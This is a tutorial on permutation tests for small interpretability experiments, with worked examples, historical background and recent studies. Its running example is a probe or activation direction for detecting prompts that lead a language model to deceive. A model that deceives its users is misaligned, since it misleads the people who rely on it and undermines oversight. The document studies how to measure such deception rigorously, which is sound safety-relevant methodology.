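# Permutation tests with shuffled labels and shuffled codes in small interpretability experiments

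## What a shuffle test asks, worked by hand on eight prompts

A permutation test, or shuffle test, is a way to judge whether two kinds of information about the same items are connected. A researcher measures the connection, shuffles one kind of information among the items, measures again, and repeats the shuffle many times. If the shuffled data almost never show a connection as strong as the original one, chance pairing is a poor explanation for the original result. The calculation uses only the observed numbers and doesn't assume they follow a bell curve. This helps in small experiments, which have too little data to check that assumption.

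Interpretability research, the study of what neural networks compute internally, produces many small experiments. Someone finds a pattern inside a model that seems to line up with a property such as honesty, based on eight or twelve cases. *Interpretability As A Science*, an essay on hypothesis testing for neural networks, argues that a single measurement of this kind means little without a distribution to compare it with. Apples may have a lot of vitamin C for a food but not much for a fruit. Similarly, a component of a network may look important for a task until someone measures the other components. Shuffling is one way to get a distribution for comparison.

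### Activations, probes, codes and seeds

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, so a researcher can choose a direction in that space and measure how far along it each point lies. This gives each token a score. To get one score per prompt (the text that goes into the model), the researcher can average over the tokens or keep only the last one.

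A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a property from activations, such as whether a sentence is true. The simplest probes consist of a direction and a cut-off.

A label is the property as the researcher records it, such as true or false, or honest or deceptive. A code is what the model, or a tool attached to it, assigns to an item. It may be a cluster number, a message that one network passes to another, an entry in a codebook (a fixed list of vectors from which a network has to pick), or a sparse feature vector (a long list of numbers, nearly all zero). A shuffle test can shuffle either the labels or the codes.

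Training a network involves random choices, such as the starting values of its weights and the order of the training examples. A seed is the number that fixes those choices. Changing only the seed produces a different network, so researchers also use "seed" to mean the training run itself.

### Seventy ways to label eight prompts

Suppose earlier work on other prompts identified a direction in a language model as a possible marker of deception. A researcher takes eight new prompts, four that lead the model to answer honestly and four that lead it to deceive, and scores each one along the direction. The honest prompts score 1, 2, 3 and 5. The deceptive prompts score 4, 6, 7 and 8. The deceptive scores look higher, although the lowest, 4, is below the highest honest score, 5. The researcher wants to know whether this difference could be luck.

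The null hypothesis is the claim under test, here that the labels carry no information about the scores. The test statistic is the number the researcher computes from the data to measure the connection between labels and scores. Here we can use the total of the deceptive scores, 4 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 25. All eight scores add up to 36 however they are labeled, so this total contains the same information as the difference between the two averages (6.25 − 2.75 = 3.5) and is easier to work with by hand.

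Now leave the scores where they are and move the labels. There are (8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70 ways to choose which four prompts to call deceptive, and under the null hypothesis all 70 are equally likely. Working out the deceptive total for each of them gives the null distribution: the values that the test statistic takes when shuffling has made the null hypothesis true. The totals run from 10 to 26 and bunch around 18, which eight of the labellings produce. The top end looks like this:

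| Deceptive total | Scores with the deceptive label | Labellings | Proportion at this total or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 1/70 = 0.014 |
| 25 (observed) | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| 24 | 3, 6, 7, 8 or 4, 5, 7, 8 | 2 | 4/70 = 0.057 |
| 23 | 2, 6, 7, 8 or 3, 5, 7, 8 or 4, 5, 6, 8 | 3 | 7/70 = 0.100 |

The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. Two of the 70 labellings reach 25, including the real one, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

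That is the one-sided p-value, which counts only high totals. It is appropriate if the researcher predicted beforehand that deception would raise the score. Without such a prediction, a deceptive total of 11 would have been just as striking as 25, because each is 7 away from the middle value of 18. The two-sided p-value therefore also counts the labellings with totals of 10 and 11. There is one of each, so the p-value becomes 4/70, or 0.057. Only the one-sided p-value is below 0.05, the conventional cut-off for significance. With so few prompts, whether the result counts as significant depends on the choice of test, which the researcher should have written down before looking at the scores.

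The 0.029 is how often a result at least this extreme would occur if the labels were irrelevant. Because the calculation is based on that assumption, it cannot give the probability that the direction has nothing to do with deception, though people often misread the number that way.

The choice of test statistic can matter even more than the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test. Suppose the researcher uses accuracy instead, placing a cut-off wherever it best separates the two groups, calling everything above it deceptive, and counting the correct calls. A cut-off between 3 and 4 gets seven of the eight prompts right. Because the researcher picked the best cut-off for the real labels, they must also pick the best cut-off for each shuffled labelling. Eight of the 70 labellings then reach seven or more correct, so the one-sided p-value is 8/70 = 0.114. Accuracy ignores how far the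 misclassified prompt is from the cut-off, so it treats a deceptive group of 1, 6, 7 and 8 as no worse than the real one.

The statistician Egon Pearson demonstrated the same problem in 1937, as described in *1920–1939*, a chapter on the early history of permutation methods (Berry et al., 2014). He took two samples of seven numbers, which allow 3,432 divisions into two groups of seven. Measured by the difference between the means, 126 divisions (3.7%) were at least as extreme as the real one in the observed direction. Measured by the difference between the midpoints (the average of the lowest and highest value in each group), only 45 (1.3%) were. Pearson had deliberately drawn the numbers from a flat distribution, for which the midpoint is the more sensitive measure. He concluded that nobody can choose rationally between such tests without information from outside the sample. A shuffle gives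 a valid p-value for any statistic the researcher fixed in advance.

### Tea, playing cards and Pitman's three papers

Most accounts trace the method to an experiment with the same 70 arrangements. In *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, which first appeared in his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*, Fisher (1956) described a woman who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. The experimenter mixes eight cups, four each way, and presents them in random order. The woman knows there are four of each kind and has to sort them. Someone who is guessing has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly, so a perfect result has a p-value of 0.014.

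There are 16 ways to get three right and one wrong. Fisher added the perfect result to these, for 17 in 70 or 24%, because an outcome is weak evidence if chance would often produce a result at least as good. Modern p-values follow the same rule, counting every outcome "at least as extreme" as the one observed. Fisher also called the claim under test the "null hypothesis", and held that an experiment may disprove it but can never establish it. In the eight-prompt example, a p-value of 0.4 would not rule out a real link that is too weak to detect with eight prompts.

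Berry et al. point to earlier versions of the idea in a 1923 paper by Jerzy Neyman on crop trials, which was not translated from Polish until 1990, and in the work of Thomas Eden and Frank Yates, who in 1933 used a random sample of permutations on the heights of wheat shoots because the full set was far too large to work through. In 1936 Fisher gave the version that is easiest to picture, in which someone writes the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen on cards, shuffles them, deals two piles of 100, and compares the average heights. There are about 9 × 10^58 ways to deal the piles, and Fisher did not expect anyone to go through them. He argued that the conclusions statisticians reach with formulas "have no justification beyond the fact that they agree with" what the cards would have shown.

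The Australian mathematician E. J. G. Pitman turned these examples into a general method in three papers published in 1937 and 1938. They covered comparing two samples, correlation, and the analysis of variance (comparing several treatments at once). Pitman wrote that the idea seemed to be implicit in Fisher's work, but half a century later he regretted writing this because he had wanted to say that he was doing something new.

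Pitman's lecture notes, *Notes on Non-Parametric Statistical Inference*, include an example much like the eight prompts. One sample is 1.2, 2.3, 2.4 and 3.2, and the other is 2.8, 3.1, 3.4, 3.6 and 4.1. There are 126 ways to split these nine numbers into groups of four and five. Pitman listed only the most extreme splits and found that the real one had the fifth-largest gap between averages, which gives a two-sided p-value of 5/126, or 0.040. For decades the method was limited to small samples because listing the splits took so much work. Now a computer can list them or, for larger samples, draw shuffles at random.

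### Random assignment and exchangeability

The calculation in the tea experiment depends on chance having decided which cups got the milk first. Fisher asked the reader to suppose that everything else about the cups, such as the strength and temperature of the tea, is already fixed, and even that these things determine which four cups the woman will choose. The probability that a random draw of four cups matches her choice is still exactly 1 in 70. Without the random draw, that probability is no longer guaranteed. For example, if every milk-first cup also contained sugar, a woman who noticed only the sugar would sort the cups either perfectly or exactly backwards, and would get a perfect score in 35 trials out of 70.

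A test justified this way is a randomisation test. The height cards are different because nobody assigned the men their nationalities. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests*, reserve "permutation test" for tests like the one on the cards, which are justified by an assumption about where the data came from. By their definition, the tea experiment is a randomisation test, although many textbooks cite it as the first permutation test.

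A permutation test assumes exchangeability, which means that under the null hypothesis, swapping labels between units would not change the joint distribution of the data. Pitman's notes give the reasoning for two samples. If both come from one population, drawing them separately is equivalent to drawing all the numbers together and then splitting them at random, so every split is equally likely.

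Pitman similarly distinguished a "closed" form of the test, in which the labels are assigned at random, from an "open" form, in which the data are samples from populations. He explained the closed form as a detective story in which a statistician is accused of tying meaningless labels to the data to fake an effect, and "the null hypothesis is that the statistician is guilty." The investigator re-enacts the crime, changing only the labelling. This can be done with pencil and paper, without regrowing the plants, because under the null hypothesis they would reach the same heights whatever their labels.

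Randomisation tests and permutation tests usually involve the same arithmetic, and *What is a randomization test?* (2022) notes that people seldom distinguish them in practice. It defines randomisation as a physical action and permutation as a step in an algorithm, so under its definitions neither term includes the other.

The difference matters when someone uses only some of the possible arrangements. A randomisation test is still valid if the experimenter drew the real assignment from the same restricted list. Hemerik and Goeman give the example of an experimenter who drops one of the 70 tea patterns, draws from the other 69, and compares the result with those 69. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) makes the same point with a trial of a drug against a placebo, and adds that the corresponding permutation calculation is not valid in general.

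A permutation test needs a set of shuffles that forms an algebraic group. The set must contain the shuffle that changes nothing, a shuffle that undoes each one in the set, and the result of doing any two in a row. The set of all shuffles qualifies. The set of "balanced" shuffles, which move exactly half of each group's labels to the other group, does not, although some people use it in the belief that it scrambles the data properly. For the eight prompts, balanced shuffles leave 36 labellings. The highest total among them is 3 + 5 + 7 + 8 = 23, which is below the observed 25, so the p-value appears to be zero. Hemerik and Goeman warn that balanced shuffles tend to reject true null hypotheses far too often.

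Interpretability researchers rarely assign labels at random. A prompt counts as deceptive because of what it contains or what the model does with it. The p-value of 0.029 therefore depends on the assumption that the eight prompts would be interchangeable if the direction had no link to the labels. If the deceptive prompts also happen to be longer, the result could come from length rather than deception.

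Random assignment is worth using when the research question allows it. For example, a researcher can write eight neutral scenarios and randomly pick four to receive an added instruction to deceive. Shuffling the labels then mirrors how they were assigned, so the test requires no assumptions about the scenarios. However, it measures the effect of the instruction, which may change the activations even when the model does not deceive.

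### Many tokens, few units

Most claims from interpretability experiments are limited by the number of units, a unit being the smallest thing that counts as an independent observation. This is true even though activations are plentiful. Eight prompts of 200 tokens each yield 1,600 sets of activations at every layer. *Interpretability As A Science* emphasizes this abundance, arguing that the whole network is open to measurement and that computing power is the only limit. That is fair for questions about the paths through one fixed network, but not for most others.

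Shuffling labels across tokens instead of prompts can make the p-value too small. Suppose the researcher scores two neighbouring tokens in each of the eight prompts, and both get the same score. There are now 16 scores and 12,870 ways to label eight of them deceptive. Fourteen of those ways reach the observed total of 50, so the one-sided p-value is 14/12,870, or 0.001. The p-value has fallen by a factor of 26, even though the extra tokens added no information. It fell because the shuffle let two tokens from one prompt take different labels, which could never have happened in the real data.

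What counts as a unit depends on the claim. For a claim about how a model represents the days of the week, the units are the seven days, so the sample cannot be larger than seven. Five hundred prompts made from ten templates form ten prompt families, and if prompts within a family are very similar, they are closer to ten observations than to five hundred. For a claim about circuits, which are groups of components in a network that together carry out a task, each circuit is one unit and needs its own investigation.

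Training runs are often the scarcest observations. A claim that training tends to produce a certain internal structure is about networks in general, so testing it requires several networks, each trained from a different seed at additional expense. A researcher who trains five networks and runs a million tokens through each has only five observations for testing that claim.

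## Deciding which units may be shuffled

A permutation test assumes that the n observations Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable. This means that (Zσ(1), …, Zσ(n)) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to n.

Exchangeability depends on the joint distribution, not just on each unit's own distribution. Two neighbouring tokens from one prompt and a third token from another may all have the same distribution individually. They are still not exchangeable, because the neighbours resemble each other and swapping one of them with the third token would break up that resemblance.

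Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Exchangeable observations can depend on each other, provided they all do so to the same degree (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014, *Permutation inference for the general linear model*). For example, the scores of eight prompts remain exchangeable if a shared opening instruction raises them all by the same unknown amount.

### Why the test works at any sample size

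Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that if the data are exchangeable, the probability of getting a p-value of τ or less is at most τ, for any τ between 0 and 1. The argument has two steps:

1. Under the null hypothesis, every ordering of the observed values is equally likely, so the real ordering is a random draw from the list of all orderings.
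2. At most a proportion τ of the orderings can rank in the top τ of the list, so the probability of drawing one of them is at most τ.

Neither step depends on n. The false positive rate can be lower than the cut-off because a small experiment has few possible p-values. For the eight prompts in the previous section, the smallest one-sided p-values are 1/70, 2/70 and 4/70, so a researcher who uses a cut-off of 0.05 will reject a true null hypothesis 2/70 of the time, or 2.9%. Without ties, the rate would equal the cut-off at every multiple of 1/70.

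### Finding the level at which labels vary

Data from language models usually have several levels. Tokens belong to responses, responses to prompts, prompts to templates, and templates to topics. There may also be several training runs. To choose what to shuffle:

1. Record which token, response, prompt, template, topic and run each set of activations came from.
2. Starting with tokens, check whether two items in the same group can have different labels. If all the tokens in a response must share a label, the label belongs to the response or to something higher up.
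3. Find the lowest level at which one item's label gives no information about the next item's label. Shuffle the labels there, and keep everything below that level together.

| Label | Where it varies | What to shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct, with one response per question | Response | Whole responses |
| The same, with ten responses per question | Mostly question, since some questions are harder | Whole questions, after averaging over the ten responses |
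| Honest or deceptive version of the same scenario | Prompt, within each scenario | The two labels in each scenario |
| Whether a token is inside a quotation | Token, but in long stretches | The whole label sequence |
| Which of two training methods produced the network | Run | Whole runs |

The procedure focuses on the labels because dependence among the activations is often harmless by itself. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, simulated 36 measurements from nine families of four and tested, with a 5% cut-off, whether they were related to a second variable when no real relationship existed. Free shuffling gave 4.9% false positives when relatives had similar measurements but unrelated values of the second variable, and 10.4% when relatives were similar on both. Shuffles that preserved the family structure brought the rate back to 5.0%.

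The same paper also analyzes real data from brain scans of about 500 people, many of them siblings. With free shuffling, cortical thickness or area seemed to be related to height, weight or body mass index in four small regions. None of these results remained significant when the shuffles respected family structure. They were probably false positives, although the true answer is unknown. The paper acknowledges that correcting for the six analyses would also have eliminated them.

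### Ten thousand tokens from fifty responses

Tokens from the same response can have very similar activations. Paul Bogdan, a neuroscientist working on interpretability, had the small reasoning model R1-Qwen-1.5B answer 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. He recorded the layer-10 activations at every token, more than 10,000 in all, and trained a simple classifier to predict which of the 50 responses each token came from. On tokens held out from training, the classifier was right over 90% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. Bogdan worried that such high accuracy might be due to a mistake, but a different type of classifier still reached 65%.

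Suppose someone uses these tokens to test whether the activations contain information about whether the model's final answer will be correct. They train a probe on a random 80% of the tokens and test it on the rest. Nearly every test token has neighbours from the same response in the training set, so the probe can score well by learning features specific to each of the 50 responses and the label that goes with them, even if the activations contain no general information about correctness.

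Shuffling labels across tokens would hide this problem. Each response would then contain a random mixture of labels, so its quirks would no longer predict them. If half the answers were correct, the shuffled accuracy would be about 50%, and a real accuracy of 90% would look significant. Shuffling labels across whole responses would expose the problem, provided the researcher retrains the probe after each shuffle. All the tokens in a response would still share a label, so the probe could learn the false labels as easily as the true ones. The shuffled accuracies would be about as high as the real one, and the p-value would be large.

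The large p-value correctly shows that the accuracy is not evidence of a link, but the experiment still needs a better split. Putting all of a response's tokens on the same side of the split stops the probe from benefiting from that response's quirks. Keeping only one data point per response, as Bogdan did in a similar situation, is simpler.

The duplicated tokens in the previous section caused the same problem without a trained probe. The error grows with the correlation between scores from the same response. Suppose each response has m tokens, and the scores of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. When labels belong to responses, the variance of the difference between the two groups' average scores is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance under a token shuffle. With 200 tokens per response and a correlation of only 0.05, this factor is about 11, so the token shuffle's null distribution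 is 3.3 times too narrow. With many responses, a two-sided test at the 5% level then rejects a true null hypothesis about 55% of the time.

### Shuffling within blocks or moving whole groups

When free shuffling is not valid, a restricted shuffle that preserves some feature of the data may be valid. The two-step argument still applies to the shorter list of orderings, as long as they are equally likely under the null hypothesis. The sets of shuffles below also form groups in the algebraic sense, so they avoid the defect of the balanced shuffles in the previous section.

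The table shows how many labellings are left for eight items, four with each label.

| Shuffle | What it preserves | Labellings |
|---|---|---|
| Free | The number of items with each label | 70 |
| Within four pairs, each with one item of each label | Differences between pairs | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 |
| Whole groups: four templates of two prompts, two templates per label | Which prompts share a label | 6 |
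| Within two length groups of four, one with one deceptive prompt and the other with three | The link between label and length | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Circular shift of one sequence | The order of the labels, apart from the join | At most 8 |

Shuffling within blocks is suitable when each block contains both labels. Suppose the eight prompts are really four scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The pairs of scores, honest first, are 1 and 4, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, and 5 and 8. A prompt can now swap labels only with its partner, which gives two options per pair and 16 labellings. In the real labelling, the deceptive prompt has the higher score in every pair, so no other labelling reaches its deceptive total of 25. The one-sided p-value is 1/16, or 0.063, compared with 0.029 under free shuffling. This is the smallest p-value possible with four pairs, so no result could pass the 0.05 cut-off.

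*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) used within-block shuffles on attention heads, the components in each layer of a language model that move information between tokens. Some of these, called retrieval heads, copy a fact from much earlier in the text. Bayram compared their weights with those of other heads, using a measure called utility. In LLaMA-2-7B, the 42 retrieval heads had an average utility 0.47 standard deviations higher than the rest. A standard t-test that treated all 1,024 heads as independent gave a p-value of 0.000007, while shuffling the retrieval label within each of the 32 layers gave a p-value of 0.43.

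Bayram attributes the gap to treating related heads as separate pieces of evidence. Differences between layers could also explain it. A within-layer shuffle keeps the number of retrieval heads in each layer the same, so if these heads are concentrated in layers where utility is generally high, every shuffle keeps that advantage. Either way, there is little evidence that retrieval heads in LLaMA-2 differ in utility from other heads in the same layer. Under the same test, retrieval heads had lower utility than other heads in Qwen2.5-7B (p = 0.0003) and higher utility in OLMo-2-7B (p = 0.0001).

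For a fourth model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, the difference was 0.07 standard deviations and the p-value was 0.9998. If the null distribution were centred on zero, a difference of that size would give a p-value of roughly 0.6. A value so close to 1 suggests that almost all the shuffled differences were further from zero than the real one. This can happen when differences between layers push the entire null distribution to one side. The real difference might then be unusually low for that distribution. Bayram's separate correlation, which adjusts for layer, is consistent with this, since it is negative for this model (−0.15). After a restricted shuffle, a two-sided test should therefore measure how far the real difference is from the centre of the null distribution instead of from zero.

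Shuffling whole groups is suitable when every item in a group has the same label. If the eight prompts come from four templates, two honest and two deceptive, there are only six ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. Winkler and colleagues note that whole-group shuffles require groups of equal size, with their contents in a consistent order. Blocks for within-block shuffles can be any size. Language model responses vary in length, so they rarely meet the equal-size requirement when each is treated as a group of tokens. The usual solution is to reduce each response to one score and shuffle the scores' labels. However, an average over 50 tokens is noisier than an average over 500, which can matter if one label tends to go with longer responses.

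Restrictions also reduce power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Winkler and colleagues measured this with 15 independent observations in five blocks of three. Free shuffling would have been valid here, so the restrictions had no benefit. Shuffling only within blocks reduced power from 48% to 35%, and moving only whole blocks reduced it from 45% to 38%. Doing both barely reduced it. With 36 observations in a nested structure, the loss was about one percentage point, so unnecessary restrictions reduce power most in small experiments.

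### How prompt length survives a free shuffle

A confound is a variable related to both the labels and the scores that can create a link between them. Suppose a researcher has twelve prompts, six short and six long, and a direction in the model that responds only to length. The short prompts score 1 to 6 and the long ones score 7 to 12. Deceptive prompts tend to need more explanation, so five of the six deceptive prompts are long. Their scores are 3, 7, 8, 10, 11 and 12, which add up to 51.

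There are 924 ways to choose six prompts out of twelve, and 30 of them give a total of 51 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 30/924, or 0.032. The small p-value correctly shows that the labels and scores are connected, but they are connected through length, so it isn't evidence that the direction detects deception. A free shuffle breaks the link between label and length as well as the link between label and score. In most of the shuffled data, about half the deceptive prompts are long, so the total is lower than in the real data.

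To remove the effect of length, the researcher can shuffle labels within strata, which are groups of items with similar values of the confound. Every shuffle then keeps one deceptive prompt among the short ones and five among the long ones. This gives 6 × 6 = 36 possible labellings, of which 21 reach 51, so the p-value is now 21/36, or 0.58.

If all the deceptive prompts were long and all the honest ones short, only one labelling would be left and the p-value would be 1. No analysis of those twelve prompts could separate deception from length, so the researcher would need new prompts.

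*Doubly Robust Kernel Statistics for Testing Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022) shows that a stratified shuffle gives a valid p-value if different strata are independent and items in the same stratum match exactly on the confounds, which makes them exchangeable under the null hypothesis. In practice, strata are often broad, so their items may not match exactly.

In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) showed pictures of written words to vision models and checked whether the ten words closest to each noun in the model's activations shared its category, such as animals or food. Words in one category might also have similar lengths, so the researchers divided the words into three length groups and shuffled the category labels within each group. For DINOv3-H, a model trained only on images, 26.9% of neighbours shared the noun's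 category, more than in any of 2,000 shuffles. But a network with random weights also passed the test, with 18.3% (p = 0.039), and it passed on brand names too (p = 0.041).

An untrained network has not learned what words mean. Its two p-values near 0.04 could be luck, but more likely, words in the same category look alike in ways that three length groups don't capture, such as having similar endings. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore compared the trained models with the untrained one as well as with the shuffles. Comparing with an untrained model is a good check whenever a stratified shuffle might have missed part of a confound.

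Narrower strata remove more of the confound but allow fewer distinct shuffles. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used probes to study word categories in the language model Pythia-160M, and shuffled labels among tokens that matched on frequency, length, spacing, type of character and the size of the token's vector. This is feasible with a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, but with twelve prompts, matching on five properties would probably leave every prompt alone in its stratum.

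For a confound such as exact word count, Winkler and colleagues recommend the Freedman–Lane procedure. The researcher predicts the scores from length alone and calculates the residuals, the parts of the scores that length does not explain. They then shuffle the residuals, add them back to the predictions, and estimate the effect of the label in a model that also includes length. Repeating this many times gives the null distribution. The procedure uses all the items, but its p-values are only approximate because fitting the line makes the residuals depend on each other. Some of the confound will remain if the researcher fits a straight line when the relationship between length and score is curved.

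### Circular shifts for sequences

Some labels vary within a response but come in long stretches. If a token is inside a quotation, the next one probably is too. Activations also change gradually from token to token. Shuffling individual tokens would destroy both patterns and make the null distribution too narrow.

A circular shift moves the whole label sequence along by some number of positions, wrapping the end around to the beginning, while the activations stay in place. For example, shifting 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 by two positions gives 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1. Each run of identical labels keeps its length, except where the end of the sequence meets the beginning. A response of n tokens has at most n different shifts, so with 200 tokens the p-value can be no smaller than 1/200. Shifts of one or two positions barely change the alignment, so the sequence contains less information than this number suggests.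 Excluding these small shifts leaves a set that is no longer a group, which is the same defect that balanced shuffles have.

Circular shifts also assume that position in the sequence makes no difference. Suppose the scores in a 200-token response rise steadily from start to finish and the label marks the second half. Of all 200 shifts, the real alignment gives the labeled tokens the highest total score, so the p-value is 0.005, even though position could be the only thing connecting the scores to the labels.

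With several responses, a researcher can swap entire label sequences between them, so that the labels from one response go with the activations from another. Every label stays at its original position, so every shuffle preserves any position effect the responses share. Eight responses allow 8! = 40,320 such pairings. The responses must be the same length, or be trimmed to the same length, and they must be exchangeable as whole units.

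## Building the null by shuffling labels

The eight-prompt example in the first section needed only one sum per shuffle because earlier work had fixed the direction. In most probing experiments, the researcher trains and tests a probe on the same small data set, so the labels affect both the probe and its score. Each shuffle then requires repeating much of the analysis.

Medical imaging researchers faced this problem first. In 2003, Golland and Fischl had a huge number of measurements from each brain scan but few patients to train a classifier on. They used permutation tests to estimate how likely the classifier was to reach its accuracy on held-out scans by chance. A probe trained on 4,000-dimensional activations from 40 prompts also has many measurements per example and few examples.

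The usual way to score such a probe is cross-validation. The researcher divides the units into groups called folds, trains the probe on all but one fold, predicts the labels in the remaining fold, and rotates until every unit has a prediction. The permutation test then goes as follows:

1. Divide the units into folds, with everything from one unit in the same fold.
2. Run the whole analysis with the real labels and record the score.
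3. Shuffle the labels at the level where they vary, within strata if there is a confound to control.
4. Keep the activations and folds as they were, and rerun every step that used the labels. This can include selecting features, choosing a layer, tuning the probe's settings and fitting it.
5. Score the held-out predictions against the shuffled labels.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times. The p-value is the proportion of scores at least as high as the real one, counting the real run as one of the shuffles.

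### What happens when a step stays outside the loop

Step 4 is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a researcher has four honest prompts, four deceptive prompts, and 1,000 features that are independent noise. Each feature has a 1 in 70 chance of giving all four deceptive prompts higher values than all four honest ones, so about 14 features will separate the prompts perfectly by luck. The researcher picks one of these 14 and then shuffles the labels. Only the real labelling gives perfect accuracy for that feature, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, even though the feature is noise.

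If the researcher instead searches all 1,000 features again after every shuffle, the chance that no feature perfectly separates a given labelling is (69/70)^1000, which is less than one in a million. Practically all 70 labellings therefore reach perfect accuracy, and the p-value for the same data is 1. The p-value of 0.014 is wrong because the researcher searched 1,000 features for the real labels but tested only one on the shuffled labels.

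Steps that never combine the labels with the activations can stay outside the loop:

| Step | Repeat after each shuffle? |
|---|---|
| Extracting activations | No |
| Rescaling activations, or reducing their dimensions without using labels | No, the result would be the same |
| Taking a list of features from earlier papers | No, if those papers used different data |
| Selecting features by how well they separate the labels | Yes |
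| Choosing the layer, settings or type of probe with the best accuracy | Yes |
| Fitting the probe | Yes |
| Balancing the folds so that each has the same mix of labels | Yes, or shuffle only within folds |

The last row matters most in small experiments. If one fold contains mostly deceptive prompts, the other folds contain mostly honest ones, and a probe trained on them will tend to predict the wrong label for that fold. Balancing the folds on the real labels prevents this in the real run, but if the researcher keeps those folds and shuffles labels freely across them, the shuffled runs have unbalanced folds and lower scores, which makes the p-value too small.

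Repeating the whole analysis for each shuffle also protects the p-value from some mistakes. For example, selecting features on the full data set before dividing it into folds is a well-known error that inflates accuracy. If the researcher repeats this error in every shuffle, the shuffled accuracies rise too and the p-value remains valid. The accuracy on the real labels is still too high to report as an estimate of how well the probe works.

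The Python library scikit-learn has a function, permutation_test_score, that shuffles the labels and refits the classifier after each shuffle. The scikit-learn example *Test with permutations the significance of a classification score* demonstrates it on measurements of iris flowers. The function repeats only the steps inside the model object it receives, so that object has to include any feature selection and tuning. The "groups" option shuffles labels within each group. If all the tokens in a response share a label, grouping by response leaves every label unchanged, so the p-value is always 1.

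According to the same page, a high p-value can mean that the classifier was unsuited to the data. A linear probe may miss information that a more flexible probe could detect.

### Two medical studies that refit after every shuffle

In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) applied the procedure to probes on neural networks that process EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Zare measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Each test kept the folds fixed and refitted the probe after each of 100 shuffles.

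One probe distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using 13,170 four-second segments. Each person has one diagnosis, so Zare shuffled the diagnoses among the 65 participants and gave each participant's new label to all of their segments. The AUROCs under shuffled labels had a standard deviation of 0.073. Another probe detected seizures, which start and stop within a recording, so Zare shuffled the labels of the 9,712 segments separately within each of the 23 patients. The standard deviation for that probe was 0.010.

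Both probes beat all 100 shuffles, with AUROCs of 0.836 and 0.793. The sevenfold difference in spread probably comes mainly from the number of labels available to shuffle, though the two tasks also used different data and networks. The spread of 0.010 may also be too small, because a seizure can last for several segments in a row.

When the null distribution is wide, an AUROC well above 0.5 may be only weak evidence that a probe works. Zare also averaged each person's segments and used a probe to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia in 59 people. The AUROC was 0.670. The AUROCs from shuffled labels averaged 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106, and the p-value was 0.099.

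Andrade (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Predicts Parkinson's Disease Severity Using Motion-Corrected QSM MRI*, repeated a much longer analysis for each shuffle. The study predicted the severity of movement symptoms in 28 people, 24 of them with Parkinson's disease, from up to 347 brain and clinical measurements. It used nested cross-validation, in which an inner set of folds tunes the model and an outer set tests it. With five outer folds, four inner folds and 100 settings, each shuffle required about 2,000 model fits. Andrade ran 200 shuffles for each of 13 sets of measurements. The best model explained 45% of the variance in severity among held-out participants. None of its 200 shuffles did as well, so its p-value was 1/201, or 0.005.

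For each set of measurements, Andrade tried four types of model, kept the one with the best result on the real data, and ran the shuffles for that type only. To include this choice in the null, Andrade would have had to try all four types on every shuffle and keep the best result.

This could easily change the weakest result. The best model using only clinical information explained 2.3% of the variance, and nine of the 200 shuffles matched or beat it, so the p-value was 10/201 = 0.0498. If any of the other three types had reached 2.3% in one of the remaining 191 shuffles, the p-value would have been 11/201 = 0.055. The 45% result is much safer, since its p-value would exceed 0.05 only if at least ten shuffles reached 45%.

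The study also tested smaller sets of measurements, limited to brain regions that earlier research had linked to movement. That selection did not use the 28 participants' scores, so it didn't need to be repeated after each shuffle.

### Keeping the predictions and shuffling only the test labels

With a separate test set, the researcher can train the probe once, record its predictions on the test set, and shuffle only the test labels. This takes much less computation than retraining the probe for every shuffle, because each shuffle only requires comparing the recorded predictions with the shuffled labels.

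Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026), in *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*, used shuffled labels to test a small network that identified digits from recordings of the magnetic fields around one man's head as he silently repeated them. They trained the network on 10,000 trials and tested it on 1,000 from a later run. It identified the digit 22.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They then shuffled the 1,000 test labels 100,000 times. About 1% of the shuffles gave an accuracy above 12.2%, and none reached 22.6%, so the p-value was 1/100,001.

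This is a restricted shuffle, as described in the previous section. The labels move only within the test set, so the training labels are unchanged, and refitting the network would give the same predictions. The test is valid if the test labels are exchangeable, which is plausible here because the digits came in a pseudorandom order. However, the digits were on a screen while the man imagined saying them, so the p-value doesn't show whether the network was decoding inner speech or vision.

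The result applies to one trained network. Kwon and colleagues trained ten networks from different seeds and wanted a typical one. Four were equally close to the median validation accuracy, so the team chose the one whose test accuracy was closest to the median. This tie-break is another label-dependent step outside the loop, but it makes no practical difference here because the ten networks' test accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

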